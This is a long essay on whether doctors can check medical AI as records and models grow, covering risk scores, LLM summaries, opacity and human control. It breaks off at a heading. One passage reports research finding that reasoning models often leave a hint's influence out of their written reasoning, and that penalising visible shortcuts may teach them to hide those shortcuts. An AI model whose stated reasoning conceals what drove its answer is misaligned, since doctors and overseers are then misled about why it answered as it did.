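# Can doctors still check medical AI? Verification, control and skill as data and models grow

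## What it means for a clinician to check an AI system

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate patients' risks, read scans, draft notes and suggest diagnoses. They generally expect the clinician who receives the output, usually a doctor or a nurse, to check it, make the decision and answer for the result. This check may stop working once a system draws on more data than a person can read and reaches its answer by steps a person cannot follow. The clinician would then still be responsible for the decision but would no longer control it, and might in time pay less attention and lose the skill needed to check the output.

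Vendors market their AI products as decision support. The bioethicists Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that the actual result is "decision substitution" if an algorithm is so complex that nobody could assess the factors behind its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame. The time limit matters because a specialist with a free week could perhaps reconstruct a recommendation, but with eight minutes per patient has to accept or reject it without doing so.

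### Inputs, logic and output

Verification means finding out whether an AI output is right for a particular patient. A clinician can check the inputs, the logic and the output. Checking the inputs means asking whether the data are correct and complete, since a blood result might be two days old or a drug allergy might be recorded in another hospital's files. Checking the logic means asking whether the conclusion follows from the data. Checking the output means asking whether it fits the patient, regardless of how it was produced.

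In an example from Janhonen and colleagues, a discharge-planning algorithm finds that a patient no longer needs a hospital bed and can have physiotherapy at home. The algorithm's logic may be faultless, and the data in the record are accurate, but they leave out that the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. A clinician who has talked to the patient can see that the output is wrong without knowing anything about the algorithm.

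The logic check has a strict form and a loose one. In the strict form, the clinician redoes the reasoning to see whether they reach the same answer. In the loose form, the clinician reads an explanation (anything shown with an output to say why the system gave it, such as a list of factors) and judges whether it makes medical sense. Senior clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a user study in nephrology and obstetrics, used the loose form. They treated AI outputs as hypotheses, probed the underlying data, and trusted the outputs when the weight on each factor agreed with their understanding of medical logic. This check can expose a bad reason, but it cannot confirm that the output is correct, because a sensible-looking list of factors can accompany a wrong answer.

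### A pneumonia score and a deterioration model

CURB-65 is a score for adults who come to hospital with pneumonia. The clinician gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic), and age 65 or over. A total of 0 or 1 suggests the patient could be treated at home, 2 suggests supervised hospital treatment, and 3 or more indicates severe pneumonia. Among the 1,068 patients in the study that produced the score, 0.7% of those with no points died within 30 days, compared with 17% of those with three.

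Suppose a woman of 72 arrives confused, with a urea of 9, a breathing rate of 24 and a blood pressure of 130/80. She scores 3, which puts her in the severe group. A doctor who doubts this can make all three checks. For the input check, the doctor looks up the time of the blood sample and may take a fresh one. If that gives a urea of 5, the score falls to 2 and she is no longer in the severe group. The logic check is adding up the points again, which takes a minute at most. For the output check, the doctor looks at her and judges whether she seems as ill as her score suggests, or whether something outside the five items, such as having nobody at home, should count for more.

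Even this five-item score slightly exceeds what a person can hold in mind unaided. Working memory holds about four chunks of information, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Five items on a card are no trouble, because the clinician doesn't have to remember them.

*Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a model too large to fit on a card. It predicts deterioration in emergency patients and runs inside the record software of a Korean hospital. The model uses 13 measurements, including the blood pressure, breathing rate and urea that CURB-65 also uses. It uses them at every quarter-hour over the previous 48 hours, which makes 192 time steps and up to 2,496 values. These pass through a neural network, a program whose internal weights come from training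 on past cases rather than from a written rule. The network produces a score between 0 and 1 for each of five events in the next 24 hours, such as septic shock or cardiac arrest. A clinician who clicks on the alarm sees the predicted event and the top three contributing factors.

The clinician can still do part of the input check here, such as retaking a blood pressure that looks wrong, but no one will confirm all 2,496 values. Missing values are a particular problem because the developers scaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and replaced missing values with 0, so an unmeasured lactate and a lactate at the bottom of the range enter the model as the same number. The clinician can't do the strict logic check, and can do the loose one only for the three displayed factors.

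The clinician can still check the output by looking at the patient, but this check is weaker than it was for CURB-65 because the model is meant to flag patients early, some of them before they look ill. If a flagged patient looks well, the alert may be a false alarm, or the patient may be the kind of case the hospital installed the model to catch. A bedside impression does not settle which. World Health Organization guidance, in an edition from the UN telecommunication agency ITU (2022), calls this "peer disagreement" between two competent experts, with the added difficulty that the doctor cannot reason with the algorithm or get it to change its conclusion.

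Hospitals accept this loss in return for better performance. Chang and colleagues compared their model with an older early-warning score that uses fixed rules. When set to catch about the same share of septic-shock cases (54% against 53%), the model raised 7 false alarms per 1,000 patients, while the older score raised 34. On American emergency records, however, the model separated septic-shock patients from others no better than the older score did (0.872 against 0.874, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which no clinician could have discovered by checking one patient at a time. After the developers retrained the model on 1% of the American data, its figure rose to 0.903.

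An input of 2,496 values is modest for the field. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) fed whole patient records into neural networks. The record of one woman with metastatic breast cancer contained 175,639 data points. A doctor reading one per second would need about 49 hours to get through them, and the model made its prediction 24 hours after her admission. It put her risk of dying in hospital at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from a conventional 28-factor score, and she died ten days after admission. This is only one illustrative case, and the study used only past records. Large models are also used in patient care. According to *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Stanford doctors have been using a model with 4,279 predictor variables since 2020 to predict whether people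 with metastatic cancer will die within a year.

### The main kinds of clinical AI

Both examples so far are risk scores, which turn facts about a patient into the probability of some event. Newer risk scores can work by simulation. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. The model generates many possible futures for one patient, and the share of those futures that contain a stroke is the stroke risk. The developers point out that clinicians can read individual simulated futures. These show what the model predicts, but not why. Epic, the largest American vendor of health-record software, plans to build a model of this type into its product in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions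 and workflow automation* (2026).

Image readers mark or grade a scan, a photograph or live video. Their logic is as hidden from the clinician as that of a large risk score, but a person with the right training can inspect the image and the output together.

Large language models (LLMs) produce text, such as a diagnosis, a summary of a record or a written line of reasoning. More than 300 health systems use Epic's AI summaries, by the company's count. To find out what is missing from a summary, a clinician has to read the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of an AI-written visit note that reads well but omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. They add that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a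 week, and that clinicians cannot review text as fast as such systems produce it.

AI agents take several steps on their own, such as using tools, acting in the health record or talking with patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues observe that an agent can reach a correct final answer through unsafe steps, so the clinician has to check the steps as well as the answer. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warns that a small mistake can also spread quickly because an agent can act across many systems at once.

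### Control, reliance and skill

Effective control means being able to notice that an AI output is wrong, and having the knowledge, time and authority to change the decision. The doctor who knows about the stairs has effective control if she can stop the discharge, but not if a bed manager makes the final decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Data & Society's list for agents is more practical but overlaps a good deal: knowledge of what the system can do, the ability to see its actions, control of its behaviour, and timely intervention. Both lists require knowledge, but people disagree about whether that has to include knowledge of the system's reasoning.

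A clinician can err by trusting an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias, a form of trusting too much, means following an automated aid's wrong advice or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a radiologist might miss an abnormality on a mammogram because the software marked nothing. The US health-research agency AHRQ notes that the bias is strongest under time pressure and heavy workload, the same burdens that hospitals bring in AI to relieve.

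Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. In the example X-ray readings in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), clinicians seem to have overridden an AI output that matched the experts' labels in a small number of cases. The paper's basic model of checking leaves out such cases because it assumes that clinicians only ever detect AI errors. A hospital makes the same assumption if it counts the AI errors its doctors catch but not the correct advice they reject.

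Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's skill through reduced practice. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who works with AI and gradually becomes less confident or less proficient at reading scans without it. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work from the start. *Deskilling dilemma* describes a resident who sees fewer common presentations early in training and so never develops the pattern recognition and fluency that expert diagnosis needs. The article treats this as a form of deskilling, but the two problems need different remedies, because an experienced doctor may need only a refresher while a trainee still needs to work through the cases. The European transplant society's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommends structured training and periodic "AI-off" practice.

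Disengagement is reduced attention and effort by a clinician who is still formally responsible. A sonographer who accepts the software's measurement of a heart chamber without looking at where it drew the border has disengaged, even if she could draw the border well herself. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, the British Society of Echocardiography warns of a similar problem, which it calls "operator's dropout". Disengagement can begin on the first day and end as soon as someone asks her to look, whereas a skill takes time to lose and to recover. Measuring unaided performance, meaning how well the clinician does the task with the AI switched off, distinguishes disengagement from lost skill.

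### The concern as four claims

With these terms the concern becomes a chain:

1. Growth in data and complexity defeats checking.
2. Without checking there is no effective control.
3. Clinicians who lack effective control attend less and lose skill.
4. Lost skill makes checking harder still.

The claims in this argument can fail separately. The deterioration model suggests that the first is true for the strict logic check, partly true for the input check, and doubtful for the output check. The second would be false if a hospital could keep control another way, such as by testing a system thoroughly on its own patients.

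The third claim may be true for reasons unrelated to the first two. Software for colonoscopy marks a suspected polyp on the screen, and the endoscopist can inspect the spot at once. If endoscopists who use it became worse at finding polyps alone, the likely cause would be lack of practice, and opacity (the condition of a system whose steps a given person does not or cannot know) would have little to do with it. AHRQ similarly notes that attention slackens, especially when a system is highly reliable. The fourth claim matters most for the largest models, because checking the output is most of what a clinician can still do to verify them, and that check depends on the clinician's own skill.

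Experiments test the first claim most directly. Researchers plant mistakes in AI advice and count how many errors clinicians catch, ideally while varying how much data or reasoning the clinicians must review. Field studies show whether clinicians attempt the check at all on a busy day. Independent tests of systems already in use can reveal failures that daily checking missed. For example, Sánchez cites a sepsis model that scored only 0.63 on the same scale from chance to perfect. The second claim is partly conceptual. Experiments cannot settle what control ought to mean, but they can show whether clinicians who cannot follow a system's reasoning still reverse its wrong decisions.

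Testing the third claim requires two sorts of study. Eye-tracking and reading times can show a drop in attention while the AI is running. Loss of skill shows only in unaided performance, which has to be measured before and after a period of AI use. A plain before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from whatever else changed in those months, so random allocation would be much better. To study never-skilling, researchers would have to follow trainees who learn with AI and others who learn without it. The many existing surveys mostly measure how worried clinicians are. A proper test of the fourth claim would measure a loss of unaided skill and then check whether the same clinicians had become worse at catching the AI's errors. None of the nine studies at the core of Sánchez's review does both.

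## Why checking gets harder as records and models grow

Longer records and more complex models make checking harder in different ways. A record can be too long to read even if the program that processes it only searches for the word "penicillin". A model can also be too complex to follow even if it has only a few inputs. More time, better search or a good summary helps with a long record but doesn't make a complex model easier to follow, and a simpler model doesn't shorten the record.

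### How long records are, and how long doctors spend on them

Emergency departments are a good place to measure the problem because doctors there often meet patients for the first time and rely on the record for their history. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the words in all the notes available to doctors when patients arrived at two emergency departments in Wisconsin. In 2006, when the hospital introduced its electronic record, the median visit had 5 earlier notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it had 359 notes and 58,662 words. In the last thirteen months of the study, 19% of visits had more text than *Moby-Dick* (about 206,000 words). The full records are even longer, because these counts leave out laboratory reports, radiology reports and notes from other health systems.

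Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of reading speed. Adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, and most fall between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, the median record of 2006 took about 7 minutes to read and that of 2022 about 4 hours. For a record of 200,000 words the sum is:

200,000 ÷ 240 ≈ 833 minutes ≈ 14 hours

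Someone who reads 300 words a minute would still need 11 hours to read 200,000 words. Doctors skim, but Brysbaert recounts an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning a text to find a particular word, and even at that speed 200,000 words take five hours. Much of the text is repeated because clinicians copy passages from one note into the next. If a doctor could skip three-fifths of the median 2022 record as copied text, the rest would still take more than an hour and a half.

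Doctors have far less time than this. Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, used software logs from 35,187 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. Senior emergency doctors spent a median of 1.05 minutes per patient reviewing the record. That is enough time to read about 250 words, or 0.4% of the median Wisconsin record.

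The true figure is probably higher, because such logs count only the time when a doctor is actively using the software, and in more than half of the visits a junior doctor or other clinician shared the work (Rotenstein and Molina, 2024, *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*). Doctors in other settings also spend longer in the record. *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, which covers 218,610 American physicians, reports about 24.5 minutes per visit for all work in the record, including writing. If a doctor spent all of that time reading, they would read about 5,900 words, a tenth of the median Wisconsin record.

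Doctors don't read everything even when they have more time. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, gave 29 physicians the real records of three patients with complicated histories. The records were 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages long. The physicians had two hours set aside for all three and worked without interruption. They spent an average of 24 minutes per record and opened about eight of the original notes, relying on the tool's summaries for the rest. They spent the least time on the longest record, but they all saw it last and may have been tired or quicker with the tool by then. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, found that ophthalmologists at an American eye clinic opened a median of one earlier note per follow-up visit, and an average of 2.6% of the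 notes available.

The eye-clinic data come from 2015 to 2017, so doctors already couldn't check every input before LLMs reached hospitals. A doctor who has read eight notes knows which eight, and can be cautious about what the others might contain. But when the doctor uses AI, its output may depend on one line in any of 359 notes, and unless the system identifies that line, the doctor doesn't know which note to open.

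### Working memory, and data that nobody reads

A doctor who did read everything would still have to combine it. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) brought together many kinds of experiment and put the limit of working memory at about four chunks. The limit appears under certain conditions, most importantly when people cannot group separate items into larger units. Doctors often can. An experienced doctor may treat a fever, a falling blood pressure and a rising lactate as a single item, "probable sepsis", which leaves room for other things. But this works only for patterns the doctor has learned. If a model relies on a combination that has no name in medicine, the doctor has to hold each part in memory separately.

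Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory holds a fixed number of items. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival theory in which people can hold any number of items, but less precisely as the number grows. Under either theory, a doctor would struggle to keep thirty laboratory values precisely in mind while weighing them against one another.

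No one has ever read some kinds of medical data in full. A genome has about 3 billion letters, which would take 95 years to read at one letter a second. A bedside monitor that samples a single heart tracing 250 times a second produces 21.6 million values a day. Clinicians see what software has extracted from these data, such as a list of gene variants or an alarm. Checking the input then means checking the sample and the equipment, such as whether the laboratory tested the right patient's blood or whether an electrode came loose. A doctor can also look at the tracing around an alarm, but doesn't know where to look if the software raised none.

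### From a weighted sum to an agent

Complexity is easiest to see with little data, such as two facts about a patient: whether their potassium is low and whether they take digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low.

The simplest model is a weighted sum, which gives each fact a fixed number of points and adds them up. In an invented example, low potassium and digoxin each count for 1 point, so a patient with both scores 2. A reader can inspect every weight, every patient value and the contribution of each fact. CURB-65 is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1. A weighted sum of 4,000 facts would take far longer to check, but no single step would be harder.

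This sum gets the medicine wrong, because the two facts together are worse than their separate effects suggest. The modeller can add an interaction, meaning extra points that apply only when both facts are present:

score = K + D + 3 × K × D

Here K is 1 if potassium is low and D is 1 if the patient takes digoxin; otherwise each is 0. A patient with both now scores 5. The reader can still see the whole formula, but there is no longer a single right answer for how much low potassium contributed. It adds 1 point for a patient who doesn't take digoxin and 4 points for one who does. A screen that lists the "top factors" behind a score has to divide the 3 shared points by some convention, and a different convention can produce a different list.

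The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five facts can combine in 26 ways, counting every group of two or more. The 2,496 values in the Korean deterioration model form about 3.1 million pairs, not counting larger groups. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants interpreted graphs of interactions. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. A specialist may manage more with familiar clinical material, but hardly enough to follow the interactions in a model with thousands of inputs.

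A deep network captures interactions between inputs without listing them. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs, replaces any negative result with zero (or applies a similar nonlinear function), and passes the results to the next layer. One layer can be written as h = max(0, Wx + b), where x stands for the inputs, W for the weights and b for a set of constants. The network needs the nonlinear step to capture interactions, because without it all the layers together would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

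An engineer with full access can inspect every weight and every intermediate value. But a first layer of 100 units on 2,496 inputs would have 249,600 weights, and redoing that layer's multiplications by hand, at one a second, would take 69 hours. The engineer would then have the same numbers as the computer but still couldn't say what they meant, because ordinary training does not require an intermediate value to correspond to "infection" or "dehydration". The strict logic check, redoing the reasoning, is possible here in principle, but it would confirm only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly.

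Developers offer partial views instead, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, an essay about software that classifies bone marrow cells, objects that knowing what influenced a prediction is different from knowing how far to trust it. A network might give a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell, which is evidence for a blood cancer, and a 48% probability of being something else, but the screen shows only "plasma cell". Showing the percentage would help, but deep networks tend to be overconfident, so fewer than 90% of the predictions given a 90% probability may be right, for instance. Detecting this requires many cases with known answers, so a doctor can't do it from one patient.

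An LLM agent adds more stages, some of which a doctor can read. Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a patient can safely start a blood thinner. The agent retrieves 12 of the 359 notes in the patient's record, summarises them, and reasons from the summary to a recommendation. If the product displays these stages, the doctor can read the list of retrieved notes, the summary and the reasoning. In that respect, an agent is easier to inspect than a risk score from a deep network.

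Each stage relies on what the previous one passed along. If the search missed a note about a brain haemorrhage nine years ago, the recommendation could kill the patient even if the summary matches the 12 retrieved notes and the reasoning follows from the summary. A doctor who checked both of these steps would find nothing wrong. Small failure rates also add up. If three stages are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, all three are right only 86% of the time. The deep network inside the LLM is also as hard to follow as any other deep network.

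Hospitals have a reason to buy such agents because nobody has time to read the record. These agents are among the most complex kinds of model, so the two causes of harder checking, too much data and complex models, often occur together.

### What opacity means

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The potassium formula may therefore be opaque to a patient but clear to the doctor, and it stops being opaque to the patient once someone explains it. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone whose nature prevents them from ever knowing all those elements. If every multiplication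 in a large network counts as relevant, the network is essentially opaque to everyone, including its developers. The definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant for a doctor, who may need to know less than an engineer.

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguishes three sources of opacity: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the training to read code, and machine learning at scale works in a way that does not fit human reasoning. A hospital could in principle deal with secrecy by insisting on disclosure, and with the lack of training by hiring someone who can read the code, but neither step would give the network's intermediate values a medical meaning. Of the three sources, the mismatch with human reasoning also grows most directly as models get larger.

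### Why written reasoning does not settle the matter

LLMs can write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but this only partly solves the problem. The model generates the written steps before its answer. They feed into the calculation of that answer and tend to make it more accurate, but the answer can also depend on something the steps never mention.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans added remarks to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and looked at the cases where the remark changed the model's answer. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason in writing, described the remark's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without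 that training. Anthropic ran a similar test with other kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), and got 39% for R1 and 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the two results for R1 show how much the figure depends on the test, but in both tests R1 often left out the hint's influence despite being trained to reason in writing.

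In medicine, the cue could be a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. An LLM might choose that diagnosis because the letter named it, then write an argument for it based on the symptoms. The doctor would think two independent opinions agreed when there was only one.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for shortcuts that appear in its reasoning, it may learn to take them without writing them down.

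Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that written reasoning should not count as an explanation, using medicine as their main example. They note that users often see only a summary from a smaller model, or a status label such as "analysing", instead of the reasoning itself. They also point out that reasoning can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer, a problem that better training would not remove.

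Lack and colleagues also suggest discouraging people from asking models for their reasons, which seems too strong when the purpose is checking. If the written steps misquote a potassium result, the doctor can look it up and correct it, though experiments would have to show whether explanations help clinicians in practice. The safer conclusion is that an error in the written reasoning counts against the answer, while the absence of one is weak evidence for it.

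### Rare errors and missing facts

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer, which can make the remaining ones harder to catch. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations. They tried 18 set-ups, mostly different instructions to the model, with 25 notes each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support.

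That sounds low, and for a single sentence it is. For a whole note it is less comforting. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one invention in a note of 40 sentences would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 ≈ 0.45

So about 45% of such notes would contain an invention, although more than 98% of the sentences a doctor checked would be right. The notes in the study were shorter, at about 29 sentences, and the same calculation gives 35% for them. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that inventions occur independently. In the study they clustered, and when several inventions fall in the same note, fewer notes contain any. One set-up, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 inventions.

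If a better model cut the rate to a tenth of that, about 6% of 40-sentence notes would contain an invention. At 15 words a sentence, each note takes two and a half minutes to read, so a doctor would read for about 44 minutes per flawed note, compared with about 6 minutes with the older model. It is hard to read the eighteenth note as closely as the first when the previous seventeen were fine. The invented sentence also looks like the others, since the same model wrote them all in the same style.

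Patients can be better off even when a model's errors become harder to catch. For example, if doctors catch 80 of an old system's 100 errors but only 3 of a new system's 10, the number they miss falls from 20 to 7. That improvement comes from the model making fewer errors, so a hospital that says its system is safe because a doctor reads every note would be giving the wrong reason.

Asgari and colleagues also found that the notes left out clinically relevant content from 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%). This percentage is not directly comparable with the 1.47%, because it is a share of what people said in the consultation, not of what the model wrote. On average, each note had about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions. The reviewers rated an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of the inventions as major, compared with 17% of the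 omissions, but omissions were so much more common that there were still more major omissions (286) than major inventions (84).

When a model invents a detail, a doctor can see it in the summary and question it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that included follow-up appointments in rheumatology and neurology that the original note never mentioned. A suspicious doctor could search the note for "rheumatology" and find nothing. Another summary left out a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose. Everything still in that summary may be accurate, so a doctor could find the omission only by reading the original note.

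In that study the source was a single note of about 800 words, which takes a little over three minutes to read, compared with one minute for the 235-word summary. Checking a summary of the median Wisconsin record by reading the whole source would take four hours. A doctor who reads an AI-written note straight after a consultation may remember what the patient said and can check the note against that memory, which isn't possible for someone reading a summary of a record they have never opened.

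Williams and colleagues examined 100 GPT-4 summaries. Of these, 42% contained invented information, 47% had omissions, and only 33% were error-free. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because in 15 cases GPT-4 had filled in words that privacy software had removed from the original, which would not happen in ordinary use. The reviewers also rated most errors as harmless or nearly so, with an average harm score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7.

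Both teams tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. Even with that model, Asgari and colleagues got down to 2 major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes by rewriting the instructions. They also cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. But the arithmetic and the difficulty with omissions apply at any error rate above zero.

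### Whether AI also makes records easier to check

A good objection to much of this is that AI can make a long record easier to search and check. Patterson and colleagues, who measured the growth of the record, propose LLM summaries and retrieval as a promising response. It is fair to compare these tools with what doctors do now, which is to read for a minute or open a note or two. A tool that searches by meaning could find the brain haemorrhage from nine years ago in seconds, even if the note called it an "intracranial bleed" and the doctor typed something else. If a summary links each statement to its source, the doctor can check a statement by opening one note instead of searching through 359. When the doctor has a particular fact in mind, the input check may well be easier with AI than without it.

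The gain is smaller for facts that the doctor doesn't have in mind. Doctors can only search for what they think to look for, and a link can only support a statement that is already in the summary. Neither helps much if the summary omits an overdose that the doctor doesn't know about. Easier access to the record also doesn't help anyone follow the calculations inside a deep network.

A second AI system could look for omissions by comparing the summary with the whole record, which no doctor has time to do. How much this would help depends on whether the two systems miss the same facts. Suppose each misses 5% of the important facts. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. If both misread the same abbreviation or pass over the same kind of note, the figure could be as high as 5%, and the doctor would see a summary that had passed its check. A doctor with one patient and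 one summary couldn't tell which figure is closer to the truth, but a hospital could find out by planting omissions in summaries of records whose contents people already know and counting how many the second system misses.

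## Whether a doctor must follow the reasoning to stay in control

No doctor can redo the calculations of a deep network, and reading an LLM's written reasoning is only a partial substitute for doing so. Whether doctors who use such systems have lost control depends on what control requires. Some philosophers and physicians think a doctor must understand how the system produced its output. Others think good evidence that the system is reliable is enough. A more radical group argues that where AI outperforms doctors, having a doctor check its output harms patients.

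*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is useful for testing all of these views. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a lump that she takes for a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify the decision, and if the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated.

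### The case for requiring understanding

The argument that a doctor must understand the system has three premises:

1. Doctors control a decision only if they can give reasons for it, answer a patient who challenges it, and recognise a patient to whom the usual answer does not apply.
2. They can do this with an AI output only if they understand how the system reached it.
3. No doctor understands how a deep network reaches its outputs.

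If all three are true, the endocrinologist does not control any decision that rests on the tool.

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend something close to the first premise in a commentary (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They hold that a doctor's ownership of a decision is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows an accurate recommendation without understanding it and the patient then follows the doctor.

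The second premise is weaker. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to reason about the decision, which doctors can do without following how the network reached its result. The endocrinologist can say that the tool finds most cancers of this kind and that she can't rule one out by eye. That is a reason for a biopsy, and doctors give the same sort of reason when they rely on a laboratory test. Doctors can't fully trace their own thinking either. Sánchez describes experts moving between deliberate analysis and fast, intuitive pattern recognition. An expert can name the features that pointed to a diagnosis afterwards, but nobody can confirm that those features produced it.

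The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have worked out what a patient would need in order to challenge an AI diagnosis. They start from European data-protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that a bare right to disagree is empty. To contest a diagnosis effectively, a patient needs thirteen pieces of information on four subjects:

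- **Data:** the types of personal data the system used, and where they came from.
- **Bias:** the data that developers trained the system on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias the developers ran.
- **Performance:** how accurate the system is, how anyone established that, the key indicators behind this diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a different answer.
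- **Division of labour:** what the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who is responsible.

None of the thirteen items is a trace of the calculation, and Ploug and Holm describe their standard as weaker than some definitions of explainability. A hospital could prepare most of the answers in advance, because they describe the product or the clinic. Only the key indicators, the alternatives and the conditions for a different answer depend on the individual diagnosis. Like "top factor" lists, the key indicators can change with the convention used to divide shared points. But staff can find out what would change the tool's answer by altering an input and running it again, without examining the network's internal workings. Ploug and Holm suggest the same method for investigating bias in an individual case.

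They expect most patients will never want all this, but they think doctors have a duty to tell patients when they have used AI advice. In a later lecture, Holm (2024) added a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI involvement. A second opinion from a doctor who hasn't seen the tool's output is a check on the thyroid result that requires no access to the network.

### Meaningful human control

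The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a person can be nominally in charge of a machine whose actions they can't influence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition is that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

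Tracking builds on "guidance control", a concept from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person controls an action if the process that led to it would have responded to a good reason to act otherwise. One can test this by changing the reasons and seeing whether the outcome changes. The discharge algorithm described earlier fails the test because it recommends discharge whether or not the patient has stairs at home. The combination of the algorithm and a clinician who asks about the stairs passes. The thyroid tool would fail if it flagged the lump identically in a healthy woman of 40 and in a woman of 92 who wants no surgery, but the endocrinologist can take the difference into account.

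Neither condition requires the doctor to follow the calculation. A hospital can test tracking from outside, and the person who satisfies tracing could be a developer or a hospital safety officer. The conditions do rule out having a doctor sign for outputs without knowing how the tool behaves. The physician and bioethicist Lantos, in *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI*, describes this risk as "retaining responsibility while ceding autonomy". In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking him whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for an AI error after the system was right the last 20 times. A court can use the physician's signature to assign blame, but the signature doesn't show that the physician could have noticed the error.

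The need to recognise exceptional patients is the best support for the second premise, but it supports it only in part. Some patients are exceptions because of how a model works, unlike the patient with stairs at home. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites pneumonia detectors that relied on features of particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. It also cites image classifiers that produced many false alarms on children's wrists, which contain growth plates, areas of cartilage that adult bones lack.

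A doctor can't tell from the child's X-ray alone that the classifier is unreliable for children. A description of the training data might not help either, since developers had trained such classifiers on patients of mixed ages. A false-alarm rate for children would help, because the doctor needs to know where the tool fails. That knowledge usually comes from testing the tool on many patients.

### The case for relying on proven performance

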